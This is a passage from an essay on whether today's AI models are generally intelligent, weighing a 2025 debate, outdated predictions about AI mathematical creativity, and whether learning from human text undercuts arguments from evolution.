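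In their 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen doubted that learning new tasks would make AI more creative, or that models could learn to make discoveries from proofs that leave out the false starts. Demski expected training on checkable problems to get past the limits of human text. In mathematics, Demski has been right so far. Some of the new proofs are creative by any ordinary standard, and models produced them despite the missing false starts. But Benson-Tilsen's main claim was about rare ideas concerning the nature of intelligence itself, and a proof about prime numbers is not that kind of idea. He can also point out that false starts waste the least time in mathematics, since a computer can reject a bad proof at once.

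Other people's predictions became outdated sooner. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast that models hadn't really solved problems that required creativity. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge judged a similar remark of his obsolete by May. Thirty-five days before the Riemann proof, Tao suggested that AI might produce one around 2050. These errors don't count against either side of the debate about a core, because neither theory predicted when any particular theorem would be proved.

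### Learning from minds that were already general

If the critics are wrong and today's models are generally intelligent, then gradient descent has found general intelligence, but with help that evolution never had. As To Pontiki notes, language models train on the whole of the human mathematical literature and much else. People with general intelligence wrote all of it, and it is full of the concepts they found useful and examples of how to reason with them.

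Because these models learn from human writing, they are a poor test of whether a search can find general intelligence from scratch. Even if evolution had found some essential module of the human mind by one-in-a-billion luck, people would still have written much the same text for the models to learn from. The models' success is therefore little evidence that evolution wasn't lucky.

A search needs useful partial solutions, and predicting text supplies plenty of them. A network that has learned only grammar makes fewer errors than one that has learned nothing, and one that can follow an argument makes fewer still. If today's language models are generally intelligent, then a learner with enough human text can get from random weights to general intelligence through small improvements. In the LessWrong post that imagined a hard module, engineers would have to copy it from the brain. Training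 on text may copy it without anyone studying the brain directly.

Critics of the models sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from the human data. People also learn most of what they know from others, and a child who grew up alone wouldn't prove theorems. Children need far less text than models do, but evolution has already shaped their brains, whereas a network has to go through both that outer search and early learning in a single training run. Once trained, Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn a new game.

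The objection also matters much less for forecasts than for the argument from evolution, because engineers who want to build a general intelligence can train it on what people have written. It would matter for forecasts if models could learn nothing more from that text. In mathematics, models have already gone beyond what people had written by practicing on problems whose answers can be checked, but those models had first learned from people.

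DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games without studying any human games, but it could do nothing else. Every AI system with anything like human breadth was first trained on text written by people.
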